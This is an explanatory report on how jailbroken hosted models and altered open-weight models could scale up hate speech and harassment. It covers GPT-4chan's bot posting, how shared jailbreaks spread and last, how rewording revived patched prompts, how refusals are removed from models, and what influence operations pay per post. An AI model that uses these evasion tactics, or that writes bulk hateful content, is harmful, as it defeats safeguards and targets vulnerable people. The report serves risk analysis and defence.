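# Mass production of hate content with jailbroken language models: how scale changes the risk

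## What the concern is and what the words mean

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to instructions. Most developers try to stop their models from writing hateful material, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to write it anyway. The concern is that people can share a working jailbreak, use a program to run it thousands of times, and use the output for propaganda or to harass someone. A single hateful paragraph obtained this way is a small matter, since people can write one without a model.

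### GPT-4chan

A widely reported early case of bulk hate text, from 2022, involved no jailbreak. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, took an openly available model and trained it further on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan with a reputation for racism and conspiracy theories. He had ten bots post the output there. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reported 15,000 posts in 24 hours and 30,000 over two such periods, about a tenth of all posts on the board. The share is Kilcher's own figure, according to Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic*, and it applies only to /pol/, though some later research wrongly gives it as a share of all of 4chan.

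Many readers thought a human had written the posts. According to Mellor, some suspected a government agent or a team of people, and users kept accusing one another of being bots after Kilcher had switched his bots off. Users could spot the bots partly because a technical slip meant they often submitted empty posts, and partly because they posted so much. The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, reports that the frequency of posting all over the board led users to conclude that a machine was at work.

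Kilcher called the experiment a prank. He asked his critics for one concrete instance of harm, or even a likely one, that older models or a simple script could not have caused as well. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, objected that he had experimented on people without their consent, on a forum with many under-age users. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, thought the bots had hardened opinions on the board and might have pushed somebody over the edge. The Gradient dismissed Kilcher's demand as irrelevant, likening it to releasing a malware kit and then pointing out, days later, that nobody had yet shown any damage. The reply is fair, but it leaves the size of the harm unknown. The only target of abuse the magazine names is Oakden-Rayner, who received transphobic messages on Twitter after she spoke up. Those messages presumably came from people, and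 Kilcher condemned them.

### From one jailbreak to many users

Kilcher, who knew the field, took roughly three months to develop GPT-4chan. Using a jailbreak avoids nearly all of that work. Finding one takes experimentation, but other people can then copy it, and a program can submit it as often as the account and budget allow.

Sometimes the copying takes no effort either. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes customised versions of ChatGPT that users set up to write hate speech and that appeared in OpenAI's public store. The researchers also measured the effect of jailbreaks by giving six models identical requests about 34 identity groups, once in the normal way and once with each of two jailbreaks. Even without a jailbreak, 340 of 3,672 replies (9%) were hateful. With one, 3,301 of 7,344 were hateful (45%), although half of the requests had neutral or positive wording.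 The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

Software can also do part of the search for jailbreaks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, built a toolkit that breaks known jailbreaks into parts and recombines them automatically. Some of the parts that worked came from public forums and code repositories, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI tested requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, not hate speech. The estimated price of a reliable jailbreak ranged from $24 for one model to more than $14,000 for others.

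### Safeguards and the two kinds of model

Safeguards are the measures meant to stop a model from producing forbidden content. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how developers usually train the model to refuse, run monitors that catch harmful output before the user sees it, and try to identify and ban malicious users. The Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests to a given model. Its testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have examined. Researchers often express the results of jailbreak tests as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the safeguard under test.

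How much of this protection remains depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can monitor how people use it, close accounts and fix weaknesses after someone reports them. An open-weight model, as the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point defines it, is a downloadable file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and redistribute, and that nobody can take back. GPT-4chan was an open-weight model. Hugging Face, where Kilcher had published it, blocked access after more than 1,400 downloads, but by then other people had put copies elsewhere. A user of an open-weight model may not need a jailbreak because, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, basic techniques can cheaply remove the trained refusals and the user can switch off any monitor.

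### Who looks for jailbreaks, and how hard they are to find

A red-teamer looks for failures in safeguards, usually to report them. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a red team at the UK AI Security Institute that finds attacks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, reports them, and helps fix the weaknesses. Developers respond to such reports differently. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, gave two examples in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. One company told his team that a fix for what the team considered a severe jailbreak was not on its roadmap, while another treated the same kind of finding as its most urgent problem.

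Some people publish the jailbreaks they find, and others sell them. Latent Space, a podcast on AI engineering, interviewed two well-known jailbreakers who argue for complete openness, one of whom co-founded a group on the chat service Discord with 40,000 members. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of the threat-intelligence service Open Measures says people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. Neither source gives a count of the people who want hateful text. Many members of a Discord group that size will be merely curious, and Aliapoulios was studying cybercrime.

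The effort needed to jailbreak a model varies widely with the request. Davies said that finding a universal jailbreak for the same model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. He attributed the gap to companies deliberately investing in protection against a narrow set of dangers. He did not name hate speech among the ten-minute categories, but he used the gap to explain why a model can look robust in its developer's documentation and yet have people posting its toxic output soon after release. Gleave compares different models, and the effort ranges from weeks of work by a determined expert for the best-defended hosted models to a few hours at most for every open-weight model his organisation has tested. Hate text is towards the easy end of both scales. The UK AI Security Institute also says that models answer some malicious requests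 without any jailbreak.

Gleave thought for a decade that attackers had the advantage over defenders. He now believes defenders have it when someone wants detailed help over a long exchange, because the model must understand the harmful aim and stay on task for thousands of words or word-pieces without any monitor noticing. This reasoning applies poorly to hate speech. The texts that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 66 words, so a single one gives a monitor little to work with. But a person who wants ten thousand of them from a hosted model has to send a great many requests through one or more accounts, and a developer can look for that pattern.

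### Hate speech, hate campaigns and influence operations

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines hate speech as speech, writing or behaviour that attacks or demeans people for who they are, on the basis of religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or another identity factor. This definition is broad, and the UN says that international law contains no universal one. Hate-speech detectors, which are programs that label text as hateful or not, also use different definitions. Shen and colleagues reviewed the seven most downloaded detectors on Hugging Face and kept only four, because the others used definitions that did not match the UN's. The same text can therefore count as hate speech in one study and as mere rudeness in another.

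A hate campaign is a coordinated series of hateful posts or messages against a person or group. Coordination matters because each message may be unremarkable, and the harm may come from their number and from the target's knowledge that somebody has organised them. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. It may use hatred but doesn't have to. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes case studies of several such operations, and the company observes that the people it catches typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, which they need to get the text to readers.

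### Why volume matters more than for weapons

Much of the public worry about jailbreaks concerns instructions for weapons, where a single answer to one person could lead to disaster. Klempner (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that a lack of capability has historically held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motive. Supplying scarce knowledge can therefore change what someone is able to do. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. A protocol is still some way from a weapon, but the models clearly increased what non-experts could do.

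Hateful text was plentiful before language models could write it convincingly. Journalists received 19,253 antisemitic tweets during the 2016 US presidential campaign, according to earlier work cited by Shen and colleagues. Researchers have debated whether jailbreaking makes a model less competent, a loss they call the jailbreak tax. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a group at ETH Zurich measured drops in accuracy of up to 92% on mathematics, while later work at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer models. Whether the loss is real matters a great deal to someone who needs a working recipe, but less to someone producing hate content, because an insult works just as well with a false statement in it.

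Volume is therefore the obvious source of added risk from a model, since that risk has to come from something other than the content of any one text. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, argued in a guide republished in 2023 that the danger of language models for extremist propaganda lay in economies of scale, because fewer people could produce more material in less time. Its researchers did not think that anyone could yet mass-produce convincing propaganda at the click of a button. Their system wrote a lot of obvious junk, and most of the rest needed small corrections by someone who knew the group's jargon. Models have improved so much since then that this assessment of their limits is out of date, which makes the concern about scale more pressing.

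Targeting is another source of risk. A person who wants to torment a particular schoolteacher or a small congregation can have a model work names, places and recent events into every message, details that a copied slogan would lack. Automated harassment can also last longer, because human harassers get bored, fall out with each other or have to go to work, while a program keeps posting as long as someone pays for it and its accounts stay active.

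### The chain from access to harm

One can write the total harm as a product of four factors:

**harm = people with access × texts each person produces × share of texts that get past moderation and reach a reader × harm per text seen**

This is simple accounting, not a measured law, but it shows where a large change may have no effect. Suppose that ten people each write 20 hateful posts a day and half of the posts reach a reader, so 100 are seen. With a jailbroken model, each person's output rises to 2,000 posts a day. If the platform responds with filters and limits on new accounts so that only one post in 200 gets through, readers still see 100. If moderation only becomes twice as strict, so that one post in four gets through, they see 5,000. Whether a hundredfold increase in output is alarming or harmless therefore depends on the share of posts that reach readers, which has nothing to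 do with language models.

The factors also affect one another. Heavy posting is easy to spot, as Kilcher's bots showed, so a rise in the second factor can lower the third. The fourth may rise or fall. The fiftieth insult of the day perhaps hurts a stranger less than the first, but for the target of a campaign, the number of insults may be the worst part. The fourth factor also combines the distress of the person attacked with the effect on onlookers who might come to share the view.

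GPT-4chan fits the scheme rather well. One person had access, the output was huge, and the bots posted on a board that required no account and allowed nearly anything. Kilcher argued, in effect, that the fourth factor was close to zero because readers of /pol/ expect vile language and bots. He also argued, in effect, that the third would be close to zero elsewhere, because most websites require a login, which would have made his way of posting impossible, and even 4chan eventually blocked him. The Gradient's reply in effect addressed the first factor. It argued that by releasing the trained model, the code to run it on a server and an explanation of how he had made it, Kilcher had done the first several steps for anyone who could program but knew nothing about AI, and who might want to target a particular person or group.

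## How jailbreaks spread online and how long they last

How many people have access to a working jailbreak depends on how fast it spreads and how long it works before a developer blocks it. The fullest measurement of both covers roughly the first year of ChatGPT and is now dated. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that users had posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: three subreddits, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. Of these prompts, 1,405 (9%) were jailbreaks.

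The researchers identified jailbreaks mostly by users' own labels, such as a tag on a Reddit post. As a check, three people separately classified a random sample of 400 prompts, and they almost always agreed. The count is therefore a good record of what people presented as jailbreaks in these places, but some of the prompts may never have worked. Comments under the posts often discussed whether the prompts worked.

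The researchers used the keyword "ChatGPT" to find Reddit boards and Discord servers, so communities devoted to other models, or to a political cause, were unlikely to be included. On the one website that required uploaders to name a target model, 93% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT.

### Who shares jailbreaks

Of the 7,308 accounts that posted prompts, 803 posted at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those (79%) did so only once. Shen and colleagues concluded that amateurs did most of the sharing. They also found 28 accounts whose owners had refined and posted jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. If those prompts were all different, 3% of the 803 accounts supplied about 18% of the jailbreaks. The owner of the busiest account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's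 Bard.

Some of the most effective prompts came from outside this core. Of 129 jailbreaks the researchers tested that had never become popular, 16 succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5. A developer who watched only the busiest accounts or the most copied prompts would have missed them.

The figure of 803 is a poor estimate of how many people had access. One person can hold several accounts, and one of the websites recorded no account names for its 79 jailbreaks. More importantly, most people in these communities only read. The Reddit board for jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 13,500 members, but only 183 accounts had posted a jailbreak there. The other members could copy any of those prompts without appearing in the data.

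### How fast they spread

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families of similarly worded prompts to track their spread. The larger families usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-collection websites 23 days later on average. The earliest and most widespread of them started on a single Reddit board on 8 January 2023. Variants appeared on other boards and on Discord from 9 February.

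Twenty-three days is slow compared with a rumour, which can cross social media in an afternoon, but quick compared with the time between model updates. The three versions of GPT-3.5 that the researchers tested came out 104 and 146 days apart, so a jailbreak had plenty of time to reach a wider public before the next version arrived. One of the three websites had a million users.

The average also covers only the time prompts took to reach a website. Nobody measured how long members of a Discord server took to copy a prompt posted there, which may have been minutes. Because the researchers tracked families of prompts, the text that reached a website could be a reworded version of the original. A family that never reached a website presumably isn't counted in the average, which would make spread look more reliable than it was.

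One family of jailbreak prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach the websites. The researchers read the comments and thought the delay might be intentional, since users had explicitly asked one another to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. The family's recorded activity spanned 159 days, and most of that period had passed before it appeared on Reddit. This is a single case and the motive is inferred, but it suggests that slow spread may not mean low risk, because a small group that keeps a jailbreak quiet may get more use out of it.

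Up to August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied 62% to 100% of each month's new jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%, and two of the large families appeared only on one site, FlowGPT. Shen and colleagues attribute the shift to users who had begun to package a jailbreak with a model and offer it as a ready-made service, using the older communities more to advertise it. Such a service lets people use a jailbreak without finding or copying a prompt. HATEBENCH later described the same arrangement in OpenAI's own store.

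### How long they last

A jailbreak's lifetime can be measured in at least two ways, by how long people keep posting it and by how long it works. Shen and colleagues found that the first varied widely between families of jailbreaks. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members, and on average two accounts posted each of these in two places over 42 days. The large families averaged 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days. The researchers suggest that people stop sharing jailbreaks that don't work. That is plausible, but part of the gap may exist because a family with many postings will nearly always have a longer interval between its first and last posting than a family with two.

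The researchers measured the second lifetime by testing the jailbreaks. For each of 13 kinds of forbidden request, GPT-4 wrote 30 questions, which the researchers reviewed. They combined every question with 55 jailbreaks, five from each of the 11 largest families, and submitted each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 samples. They counted an attempt as successful if the model answered the question. In the hate-speech category, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 13% of the questions without a jailbreak, 59% with an average jailbreak and 99% with the best one. For GPT-4, the figures were 24%, 51% and 100%.

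A jailbreak counted as successful if the model gave an answer, but the tone of the answer depended heavily on the prompt. Across all 13 categories, one family of jailbreaks that began on Discord produced toxic replies more than 22% of the time, according to an automatic toxicity score, compared with 0.01% for the earliest family. Someone looking for abusive text would therefore have had fewer useful jailbreaks to choose from than the success rates alone would indicate.

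Five of the jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. This means only that the text was still available, not that people had used it continuously. To see how long jailbreaks kept working, the researchers ran them on three successive versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives the attack success rates across all 13 categories.

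| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | 55 prompts from large families: average | Best of the 55 | 129 other prompts: average | Best of the 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The June update made almost no difference. In November, 39 of the 55 prompts (71%), including the ones that had worked best before, fell below a 10% success rate. Success rates also fell in the smaller families, though three of their prompts still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

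With no jailbreak (first column), the model answered forbidden questions about as often in November as in March. (The rate is high because the categories include requests for legal and financial advice, which it usually gave.) When the researchers put a blocked jailbreak in front of a harmless sum, the November version refused to do it. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard against the jailbreaks themselves. If so, the model had not become any better at judging whether a request was harmful.

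This kind of safeguard is vulnerable to changes in the text, and light rewording restored much of the jailbreaks' lost success. Depending on the kind of rewording, the average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, and the best rose from 48% to as much as 86%. Improving on the blocked version usually took fewer than ten attempts. An update can therefore disable a jailbreak's exact wording overnight, but reworded versions from the same family can keep working.

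A jailbreak that works only briefly may still be enough for someone producing hate text in bulk. A program that collected one reply a second would have 86,400 in a day if the account stayed open. The text remains usable after the jailbreak stops working, so a person can stockpile general abuse and post it months later. But a campaign that has to respond to the news, or to what its target said yesterday, needs lasting access, so an update like the one in November is a real obstacle.

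None of this applies to open-weight models, because a developer cannot patch a copy that someone has downloaded. In 2023, users of these models often didn't need a jailbreak anyway. Dolly, an open-weight model that Shen and colleagues tested, answered 89% of the hate-speech questions without one.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to a repeat of this work is a much smaller study, *PrompTrend*, in which Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) monitored Reddit, Discord, the code-sharing site GitHub, Twitter and security forums from January to May 2025. After removing duplicates and damaged files, they had 198 items, 42.9% of them from Discord, 31.3% from Reddit, 18.2% from GitHub and the rest from forums. The study was a single snapshot and did not follow any item from place to place, so the Discord figure shows where the researchers found jailbreaks, although their discussion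 describes it as the share first seen there. Discord's importance is consistent with the 2023 results, but its role as the place of origin remains an assumption.

Gasmi and colleagues tested each of the 198 items in 71 altered forms on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The success rate was 2.8% for items from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit, 1.7% for the forums and 1.3% for GitHub. These rates are far below the 68.5% of early 2023, and better safeguards probably account for some of the drop, but the tests were very different. Shen and colleagues used prompts from the families that had become popular, while Gasmi and colleagues averaged over everything they had collected and over dozens of alterations, some of which may have broken prompts that worked. Gasmi and colleagues also counted only clear successes, and 45% of all replies were partial or ambiguous. Elsewhere they report success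 rates of 11% for low-risk items and 17% for moderate-risk ones, which is hard to reconcile with an overall average of 2%, so the exact level deserves little trust.

Even if 2.8% is right, it is an average. It could come from a few prompts that work often and many that never work. A person who wanted bulk text would then discard the failures and submit the rest thousands of times. If every prompt worked once in 36 attempts, a program could keep trying, but the developer would see 35 suspicious requests for every success.

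Newer models were not always better at resisting jailbreaks. In this study, jailbreak success rates on OpenAI's models fell from 1.9% for a version from May 2024 to 0.6% for GPT-4.5, while on Anthropic's they rose from about 1% for older models to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The UK AI Security Institute found something similar in data from a public competition, where a model's general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to attack. A more capable model therefore doesn't automatically resist old jailbreaks, and its developer has to work on that separately.

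The Institute's own tests show how much that work can achieve. Its red-teamers attacked two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, with requests about biological weapons. Breaking the first took ten minutes because a publicly known weakness still worked, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. An attacker who relies on jailbreaks posted by others would have succeeded on the first model but probably not on the second. The Institute adds that basic, widely available jailbreaks still work on some very recent systems.

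FAR.AI's tests from July 2026 show the same split. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describing what appear to be the same tests, reports tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the two weaker models, all combining simple public techniques. This extends the lesson of the 2023 rewording tests, since individual prompts stop working but the ideas in them keep circulating and people can recombine them. A model that resists every attack in one test may still be vulnerable to others, as AI Frontiers also reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

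Nobody seems to have systematically measured how soon after a model's release the first public jailbreak appears, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Shen and colleagues date the first ChatGPT jailbreaks to the day of its release. In 2026, CybersecAsia reported that the UK government's testers had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours of starting, and that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. The second discovery led the US Commerce Department to impose export controls, and the model was unavailable worldwide for a time. The testers and researchers were professionals, and what they found did not necessarily reach the public. These two cases therefore put a rough limit on how long a determined expert needs, but they don't show how long an amateur on Reddit has to wait.

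Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5 with an updated filter that it says blocks the jailbreak more than 99% of the time. That figure is for one specific jailbreak, and given the experience of November 2023, it would be useful to know how well the filter blocks reworded versions.

Almost all of this recent testing concerns weapons and cyberattacks, where developers have concentrated their effort. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore an encouraging sign of what a developer can do if it tries, but they provide little evidence about how long a jailbreak for hate speech would last on either model.

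### What public posts leave out

Counts of shared jailbreaks include only those that researchers could see. Gasmi and colleagues covered only English-language public forums, and they acknowledge that better jailbreaks may circulate in private. Shen and colleagues entered Discord servers that require an invitation, but they found them through a public directory. Neither group looked at Telegram, where people reportedly sell jailbreaks, or at 4chan. They also did not look at the forums where extremists share tips, which could be the most relevant places for hate text.

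It is hard to judge how much this hides. Gasmi and colleagues gave each item a risk score from 0 to 100, found none above 47, and inferred that people keep the most serious jailbreaks to themselves. They may be right, but serious jailbreaks might also be rare. And a third of the score came from how much attention an item had attracted online, so a powerful jailbreak that few people had discussed could not have scored very high.

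The gap between the number of people who share jailbreaks and the number who use them is probably larger. Grosse and Ebert surveyed a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in mid-2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. Of the 906 regular users who completed the main survey, roughly a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give. Together, these figures imply that about one in eleven British adults had tried this, compared with 803 accounts in the entire 2023 collection.

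That comparison shows how little of the activity appears in public posts, but not all of those people are a threat. The survey counted any attempt to get past a refusal, which would include rephrasing an innocent question. Most said they did it out of curiosity, for fun or to find information.

Researchers have had to guess which shared jailbreaks people actually use. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of how to keep jailbreak detectors up to date, used votes on a prompt-sharing website to simulate a stream of daily attacks. It assumed that novices pick the prompts with the most votes and that experienced users pick those gaining votes fastest. These assumptions are reasonable, but they aren't based on observations of what users do.

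An operator that holds all the records can observe copying directly. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) used an online game in which players attack one another's AI defences with short texts. The researchers could see which texts each player had received, whether the attack had succeeded, and whether the player then used the same text on somebody else. They compared this with texts that were circulating at the same time but had not reached that player. Because the game rewards attacking, its rate of copying can't be taken as the rate among people who want to harass someone. But a developer that hosts a model has similar records and could, in principle, measure how a jailbreak passes from account to account.

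In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed 2.2 million real chatbot conversations from six public collections. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic score rated both the user's messages and the model's replies as toxic, and as a failed one if only the user's were. They found 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures, so users who wrote something toxic got a toxic reply about a third of the time. This definition includes people who merely swore at a chatbot that swore back, and it misses politely worded requests for hateful text. The attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, even in the collections from hacking events.

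Creo and colleagues found that in the one large collection with dates, users' toxicity stayed about the same over time, while the toxicity of the replies fell in June 2023 and remained lower. They credit updates to the models. This seems to conflict with the table above, in which the June version of GPT-3.5 was almost as easy to jailbreak as its predecessor. One explanation is that most of the toxic users simply asked, without the shared jailbreaks that researchers had been counting, and the update made the models better at handling such requests. The results might also differ because one study scored toxicity and the other counted any answer to a forbidden question.

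*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examined a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground cybercrime forums and chat channels. Many users were interested in generative AI, but most of those who took it up used ordinary commercial products, and the researchers judged the role of jailbroken models as hacking instructors to be overstated. They also found encouraging signs that safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm. The finding about hacking instruction may not apply to hate speech, because writing abuse takes very little skill, while hacking takes skill that beginners prefer to learn from other people. The researchers did see AI making a difference in activities that criminals had already automated, such as running social media bots.

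## Where unrestricted text comes from and what it costs in bulk

Someone who wants hateful text in bulk can reuse another person's jailbreak on a hosted model, have a program search for a new one, or run an open-weight model. Reusing a jailbreak takes the least skill. The user needs an account, the copied prompt and money for the output. The hosted model is also more capable than any a home computer can run. But the developer can disable the jailbreak with an update, as OpenAI apparently did in November 2023, or close the account.

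A program that finds new jailbreaks makes its user less dependent on the ones other people post. Research from 2025 found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, can find jailbreaks with little human help. FAR.AI's estimates of $24 to more than $14,000 for a reliable jailbreak are for weapons and cyberattacks, so a jailbreak for hate speech probably costs less. If a $14,000 jailbreak lasted for 10 million posts, it would cost about a seventh of a cent per post. If the developer blocked it after 10,000 posts, it would cost $1.40 per post, roughly three times what a paid writer costs on the figures below.

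An open-weight model takes more effort to set up and needs suitable hardware, but the developer can't monitor or block the person using it. Whether the user also needs a jailbreak depends on the model and on whether anyone has altered it.

### How readily open-weight models write hateful text

Unaltered models vary widely in how often they comply with harmful requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran 21 open-weight models on four sets of test prompts and used two of those models to label more than seven million replies. On one set, a small DeepSeek model gave harmful replies to 29.7% of the harmful prompts, while a Falcon model gave none. How often a model refused harmless requests barely predicted how it handled harmful ones. One model refused 41% of the harmless prompts but still complied with 12% of the harmful ones.

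When the prompts were hateful remarks about particular groups, the rates of harmful replies were much lower. The same DeepSeek model stayed below 0.6% for every group, and the highest rate for any model was 9%, for prompts about people with mental disabilities. This is evidence against the claim that every open-weight model will write hate on request, but it is weaker than the low rates suggest. These prompts mostly test how a model reacts to a hateful remark, while someone running a campaign would tell the model to write one. The two labelling models also often disagreed about which replies were harmful.

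For *The Safety Divide*, researchers at the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, made more direct requests. They put ten prompts to 17 open-weight models, ten times each. A request for Holocaust-denial material produced harmful content in 14% of replies, or about 24 out of 170. None of the models refused a prompt about an antisemitic conspiracy theory, although a model can also handle such a prompt well by explaining what is wrong with the theory. The researchers identified harmful content partly by searching for keywords such as "racist" and "discriminate", so a reply that condemned racism might have counted against a model. They also reviewed replies by hand, but acknowledge that some errors may remain.

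ADL also tested two hosted models. GPT-4o produced no harmful content, but the newer GPT-5 produced some in 26% of its replies, compared with 5% for the best open-weight model on this measure. ADL thinks part of the reason is that OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give partial answers where GPT-4o would have refused. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article published by the Combating Terrorism Center, also found no clear safety divide between hosted and open-weight models. In its tests of 27 models with requests related to terrorism, the two safest were Anthropic's hosted Claude and the open-weight Falcon 3. Overall, the models fully refused 57% of the requests and gave a warning but still supplied the content for another 15%.

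Jailbreaks increase the output of hate from open-weight models, as they do from hosted ones. In *Guardrail Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Language Models*, Münker and Sartori used jailbreaks to request antisemitic content from seven models released in 2023 and 2024, and collected 100 replies from each. An automatic classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1 according to its confidence that the reply was hateful. The models' average scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and the larger models were no safer than the smaller ones. These averages are not the share of replies that were hateful. The range of styles may matter more for propaganda. One model alternated between slang and a pseudo-academic tone in which it cited known Holocaust deniers as scholars. A campaign could use both styles without hiring writers skilled in them.

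Altering the model itself makes the biggest difference to how often it complies with unsafe requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) compared 20 models modified to remove refusals with five unmodified ones, using 50 unsafe requests that covered disinformation, stereotyping, crime and other categories. Nearly all the requests were made without a jailbreak. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0%. In *Guardrails Under Test*, the two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

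Most users don't have to alter a model themselves. By September 2025, Sokhansanj had found 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face that appeared to contain altered models. They had 43 million recorded downloads, only slightly more than the 38 million for a single popular ordinary model, and one person may account for many downloads. The search terms also included "roleplay", so some of these models exist for fiction or erotica. Michigan Public reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024, and that new software had automated work that used to require an expert. It described the evidence on how people use these models as anecdotal.

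### How far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones

A person might still prefer a jailbroken hosted model if it wrote much better text. On general ability, the best open-weight models are now months behind hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them using an index that combines many tests. For each leading open-weight model, it finds the date when a publicly available hosted model first matched that model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released in November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

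Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may have tuned them to the public tests. If so, the scores Raschka relies on may overstate those models' abilities.

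These comparisons concern the largest open-weight models, which few individuals can run. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The most common size among the altered models Sokhansanj found was about 8 billion parameters, some 350 times smaller. An individual at home is therefore likely to be using a much less capable model than those in Raschka's comparison, and removing a model's refusals can also make it perform worse.

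Open-weight models' lag of a few months behind the leading model probably matters little for short abusive posts. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) reports that many smaller open-weight models performed about as well as much larger ones at writing false election material, and that some would run on an ordinary personal computer. If a small model from 2024 could write a passable fake news article, a model a few months behind the leading one in 2026 can write an insult. The lag matters more for long conversations with a target, or for posts in a language or subculture that small models handle badly.

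### What a post costs

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) is the most detailed public analysis of the economics. Musser, a researcher at Georgetown University, examined how much a language model would save a paid propaganda operation that produces short social media posts. His method also applies to hateful posts, as long as someone is paying for the work.

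He began with posts that people write. If a worker earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts in that time, each post costs:

**cost of a human-written post = w/L**

Job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values from these ranges. The cost ranged from $0.06 to $1.91 a post and averaged $0.44.

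In the second method, a model drafts posts and a person reads each draft and either approves it, perhaps after a light edit, or rejects it. Suppose this is α times as fast as writing a post from scratch. The worker then gets through αL drafts an hour, and each draft costs w/(αL) in wages, plus a computing cost, *IC*. If only a share *p* of the drafts is usable, the operation needs 1/p drafts for every post it publishes:

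**cost of a checked post = (w/(αL) + IC) / p**

Using the model is worthwhile when this is less than w/L. Computing is cheap compared with labour, so the condition is roughly α > 1/p. A person who checks drafts five times as fast as they could write them breaks even when one draft in five is usable. Across all of Musser's combinations, the average break-even p was about 0.25, with a 95% range of 0.12 to 0.51. A highly reliable model could cut content costs by up to about 70%.

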